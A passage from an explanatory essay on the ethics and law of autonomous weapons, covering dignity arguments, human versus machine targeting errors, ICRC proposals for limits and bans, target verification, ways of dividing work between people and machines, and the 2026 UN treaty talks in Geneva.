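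Kahn takes the charge of contempt seriously, granting that although nobody minds if a university uses a robot to exterminate vermin in a derelict building, using a similar robot on people may well suggest that they are vermin too. But Kahn distinguishes basic dignity, which covers our most fundamental ability to direct our own lives, from less basic kinds, over which it almost always takes priority. Kahn argues that failing to protect civilians violates their basic dignity, while contempt for enemy soldiers, who would be attacked anyway, violates a less basic kind.

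Kahn admits to stating that ranking "rather dogmatically", but it is plausible in these cases. Suppose the disciplined company would kill ten civilians by mistake and the machines would kill none. It would be hard to tell the victims' families that the company had to be sent because machines would have insulted the enemy's soldiers. Heyns would still forbid fully autonomous weapons, even if they saved many lives.

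Heyns's argument has an imperfect parallel in German law. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and weighed their lives by number. But those passengers were innocent people whom the state would have killed deliberately, while the machines in Kahn's example deliberately kill only soldiers whom the company would also have been entitled to kill. Lin, who describes the ruling in Defense One, also says the parallel is not obvious.

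A more practical reply is that such examples are too neat. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects that moral defences of autonomous weapons are often abstract and idealised. It argues that the weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets. Routine and authorisation from above already wear down moral restraint in organised killing, and the technology strengthens both. In the trench example, this would harm the officer who launches drones every day and the society that officer serves. It would also threaten future victims, because an army that has stopped thinking of its enemies as people may choose wider areas and looser target profiles. Whether that happens is a factual question that thought experiments about a single perfect attack cannot answer.

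### Could a designer build respect in?

Skerker and colleagues object even to a machine that behaves exactly as a conscientious soldier would. They think the attack still lacks a person who understands what the killing means and has the guard's permission to attack him. A designer therefore could not satisfy these critics by making the drone wait before firing, or by giving it a variable for the gravity of killing, like the one for guilt in Arkin's robot.

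Similarly, if software writes an apology and sends it in your name to someone you have hurt, without your knowledge, you have not apologised, however good the wording is. If dignity requires a relationship between the killer and the person killed, it is the wrong kind of thing to encode. By contrast, childhood and surrender are hard to encode because the evidence is ambiguous and the rules do not cover every case.

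If the critics are mistaken and the drone is only the officer's weapon, there is still no respect to encode in it, because any respect or contempt is the officer's. The trench example gives some support to this view, at least for weapons without purposes of their own. The weapon's design then matters because it affects what the officer can know. An officer who sends a drone to one trench for five minutes may have seen nearly everyone it could kill. If the drone searches a whole district for a day, the officer knows the people it kills only by a description.

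## Which decisions should stay with people?

The arguments about dignity would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. But real machines and soldiers both make mistakes, so an army choosing which decisions to hand over also needs to know whether machines or soldiers make fewer.

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks machines could come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* lists several advantages from his work, including better sensors, having no life to protect, and freedom from hatred and from "scenario fulfillment", the habit of forming an expectation about the enemy and then ignoring whatever does not fit it. The Predator crew over Uruzgan did something very like this.

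Trabucco and Heller complain that critics measure machines against an ideal soldier. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and fighting vehicles they lost, and friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see one in someone else's hand. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt gives another example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them.

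*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that in close ground combat, AI should only inform the decision to fire and people should make it, even though Ramos once made it wrongly. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and it fired on the wrong position, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

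The platoon fired, and a machine with the same three reports might well have done so too, so the incident does not show that people judge better. Ramos's account is better evidence about responsibility than about judgment. Ramos told the commander at once that the decision had been Ramos's own, which no machine could have done. Ramos also argues that soldiers can use context to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. They can, but how often they get it right compared with a machine has to be measured.

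Trabucco and Heller propose a way to compare people and machines on the tasks a targeting decision requires. In one of their scenarios, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. To spare them, a soldier or a machine has to recognise civilian clothes, notice that the women wear no fighters' badge, see that they are not digging trenches, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Researchers would measure how well people and machines do each task now, estimate how much each could improve, and map the situations in which one does better. Trabucco and Heller expect machines to eventually do better than people in at least some situations.

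Measurements would be more useful than estimates of future improvement. A fair trial would present the same scenes to machines and to tired, hurried soldiers, including some with AI advice, the arrangement Ramos wants. It would also have to be large. If a machine made no unlawful attacks in 3,000 independent scenes, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate was below one in 1,000, because a machine with exactly that rate would get through all 3,000 without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time. The result would hold only for scenes like those in the trial.

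Such a trial could show who breaks the law less often in those conditions, but it would show who would spare the girl with the goats only if the testers decided beforehand to count her death as a mistake.

### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC holds that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge every possible strike before activation, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. A person can do this only if very little is likely to change.

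The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. A warship or a military radar will normally still be a lawful target in an hour, but a civilian lorry carrying troops may not be. A soldier can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or being badly wounded.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a particular fighter has a 1 per cent chance of gaining protection in each minute. The chance that he has done so is about 5 per cent after five minutes and about 45 per cent after an hour. If the chance for a warship is one in 100,000 per minute, it is only 0.06 per cent after an hour. A time limit therefore protects people much more than it protects ships, but even a short one leaves some risk.

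Radars pose difficulties too. A mobile radar remains a lawful target if its crew parks it beside a block of flats, but the expected harm to civilians is much greater. The ICRC would therefore also limit how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it can make, and would keep it away from civilians. Where feasible, someone should supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Otherwise it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

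For weapons that target people, the ICRC doubts that such limits would be enough. Besides the difficulty of recognising surrender, it points to the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A drone swarm that kept attacking wounded soldiers could break that rule. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and any whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict.

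The ICRC's main precedent is landmines. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that these rules were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC adds that a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would match present practice and would work best if adopted before anyone develops them. That part of the argument is out of date, since autonomous drones killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024.

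### Would a ban follow from the law?

Schmitt's article was a reply to *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt distinguishes unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful ones. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. The missiles were still lawful weapons because Iraq could also have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt argues that a weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians at all might likewise be lawful to use against tanks in a remote desert. An anti-personnel weapon intended for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction.

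Wood takes the same view in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. A weapon that finds tanks by sound or ground vibration might attack a bulldozer by mistake. Whether a commander may use it depends on how many bulldozers are nearby, how much destroying the tanks matters, and whether a more discriminating weapon is available. Wood concludes that the principle of distinction rules out particular uses but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems.

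The ICRC is asking for new law and doesn't claim that existing law already forbids all autonomous weapons. This account of existing law is a good answer to anyone who does claim that, but it cannot show that new law would be a mistake. A commander could have used anti-personnel mines lawfully in an empty, fenced field, but states banned them because of the harm they did elsewhere.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to trust commanders to decide case by case. Wood's approach requires them to know where a weapon fails and not to use it there, even when they badly want to. A ban would prevent some bad decisions but also some good ones, such as using the drone in Wood's headquarters example, which would kill fewer civilians than the bomb. The history of mines is a warning but an imperfect guide, because a drone can stop after ten minutes, while many mines stay dangerous for years.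 Schmitt also called a ban premature, arguing that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That was a reasonable point in 2013, but it no longer applies.

Schmitt proposes that a weapon could handle doubt by calculating how likely a person is to be a lawful target. Recognising a child would lower the figure, and seeing a weapon or a missile launch would raise it. Human operators would set the level of doubt at which the machine holds fire, and Schmitt would tolerate more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. Childhood would count only as evidence that someone is a civilian. Once a child started shooting, hardly any doubt would remain, and the machine would treat the child as it would an adult. A designer who wanted the extra restraint that Provost asks for would have to add it separately, because legal compliance alone would not provide it.

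### Who checks the target?

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Exeter law professor Sari divides the legal duty to verify targets into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the last task when the weapon is activated, because there is no particular object to confirm yet. A person can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

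How much this leaves to the machine depends on the weapon. Before launching a Harpy drone, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and store their signals. The drone then looks for a matching signal. Since the signal is enough to identify a radar as one of these targets, the drone has little left to judge.

Sari's second example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with target-recognition software. Sari imagines such a weapon searching an area for both artillery and air-defence vehicles. It would have to classify vehicles by learned features of their appearance, choose among several, and track one until impact. Appearance is only a proxy for the facts that matter legally, so the machine would do more of the checking. A weapon that looked for fighters without uniforms would do even more of it.

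Sari uses this analysis against the ICRC's claim that people must make all the legal assessments. If people had to make them all, and nobody could finish before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept. Sari therefore thinks machines may do some of this work. Where people can check a target more reliably than the machine and it is feasible for them to do so, the duty requires them to be involved. But if waiting for them would destroy the military advantage and barely improve protection, the machine may do all four tasks, provided it can do them well enough.

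The ICRC could answer that a commander can sometimes check a whole group at once. If the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, a commander who checks the area in advance has checked every ship the weapon could hit. This works for the targets the ICRC would allow, but not in a village, where somebody still has to check each person. Current software is poor at that check, so Sari and the ICRC would probably reject many of the same uses today. They would disagree if the software became good enough, because Sari would then have no objection.

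The same problem of timing affects proportionality, since nobody can weigh the harm from a strike without knowing where it will land. Sari describes three solutions. The weapon can send what it has found to a person, which takes time. It can judge proportionality itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes it much less useful, especially where civilian property is almost everywhere.

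### Four ways to divide the work

The practical proposals differ in how much they ask of the machine.

| Option | What the machine has to do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, place and time | Recognise one kind of object | Find a place where nearly every match is a lawful target |
| Human approval of each strike | Find and propose a target | Judge that target |
| Machine-readable emblems | Detect an agreed signal | Issue the signals and make every other judgement |
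| A machine that may only veto | Recognise something protected | Choose the target |

*Limits* require almost no moral judgement from the machine if people set them well. They would have protected the girl with the goats by keeping the weapon off her mountain. They are of little use to an army that wants to fight in a town, and they depend on the place not having changed since someone last checked it.

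With *human approval*, the machine doesn't have to make moral judgements as long as the person really judges each target. But the person can end up barely checking, as with Lavender's list, where each name reportedly got 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours, so an army that wanted proper checks would need far more officers or far fewer targets. Approval also needs a radio link, which the enemy may jam.

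According to Sari, some governments worry that a system could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if a person merely rubber-stamps its proposals. A treaty on autonomous weapons might then set no standard for how carefully that person must check them.

With *emblems*, the machine only has to detect a signal. Detecting one is a reason to stop, but a missing emblem doesn't show that someone is a lawful target, because most civilians will never have one. A government can equip a hospital with an emblem much more easily than it can equip a girl herding goats.

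A *veto*, as in the minimally just weapon, requires more of the machine's perception but never adds a target. A veto could also help a human crew. In Kabul, software that spotted the child on the video and held the missile back might have prevented the strike, although the team would still have been wrong about the water containers.

An army can use several of these together, for example by confining autonomous attacks to radars and warships, requiring approval for any strike near people, and adding a veto to both. No machine would then have to decide that a person may be killed. But some attacks would come too late or not happen at all, which would most disadvantage commanders facing an enemy without such rules.

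### What governments have agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. The expert group's text of September 2026 gave the talks a shared description of the weapons. Sari analyses the chair's draft from June, which would prohibit some systems and require states to follow the law of war when using the rest. The draft calls for human judgement and control, but not for constant direct control, and it rules out transferring responsibility to machines. Sari mainly criticises the draft for not specifying which tasks people may delegate, which the ICRC and its critics disagree about.

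The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide on next steps. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, and the talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Jurist attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

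The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not create any legal obligations. The experts will continue drafting until 2028, and the conference left it to them to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Ziegler (2026) describes the outcome as minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Any one member can still block a binding text.

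The United States relies on its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and Sari still takes the American definition from the January 2023 version. The 2012 version, which Schmitt quotes, required training so that operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force", and the 2023 version keeps that standard. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The standard is broad enough to cover both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that looks for soldiers, but it does not specify how much judgement is appropriate for either.

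On 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. States that want such a ban could negotiate it outside the convention, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That treaty greatly reduced the number of mine victims, but the ICRC admits that some military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential enemies do.
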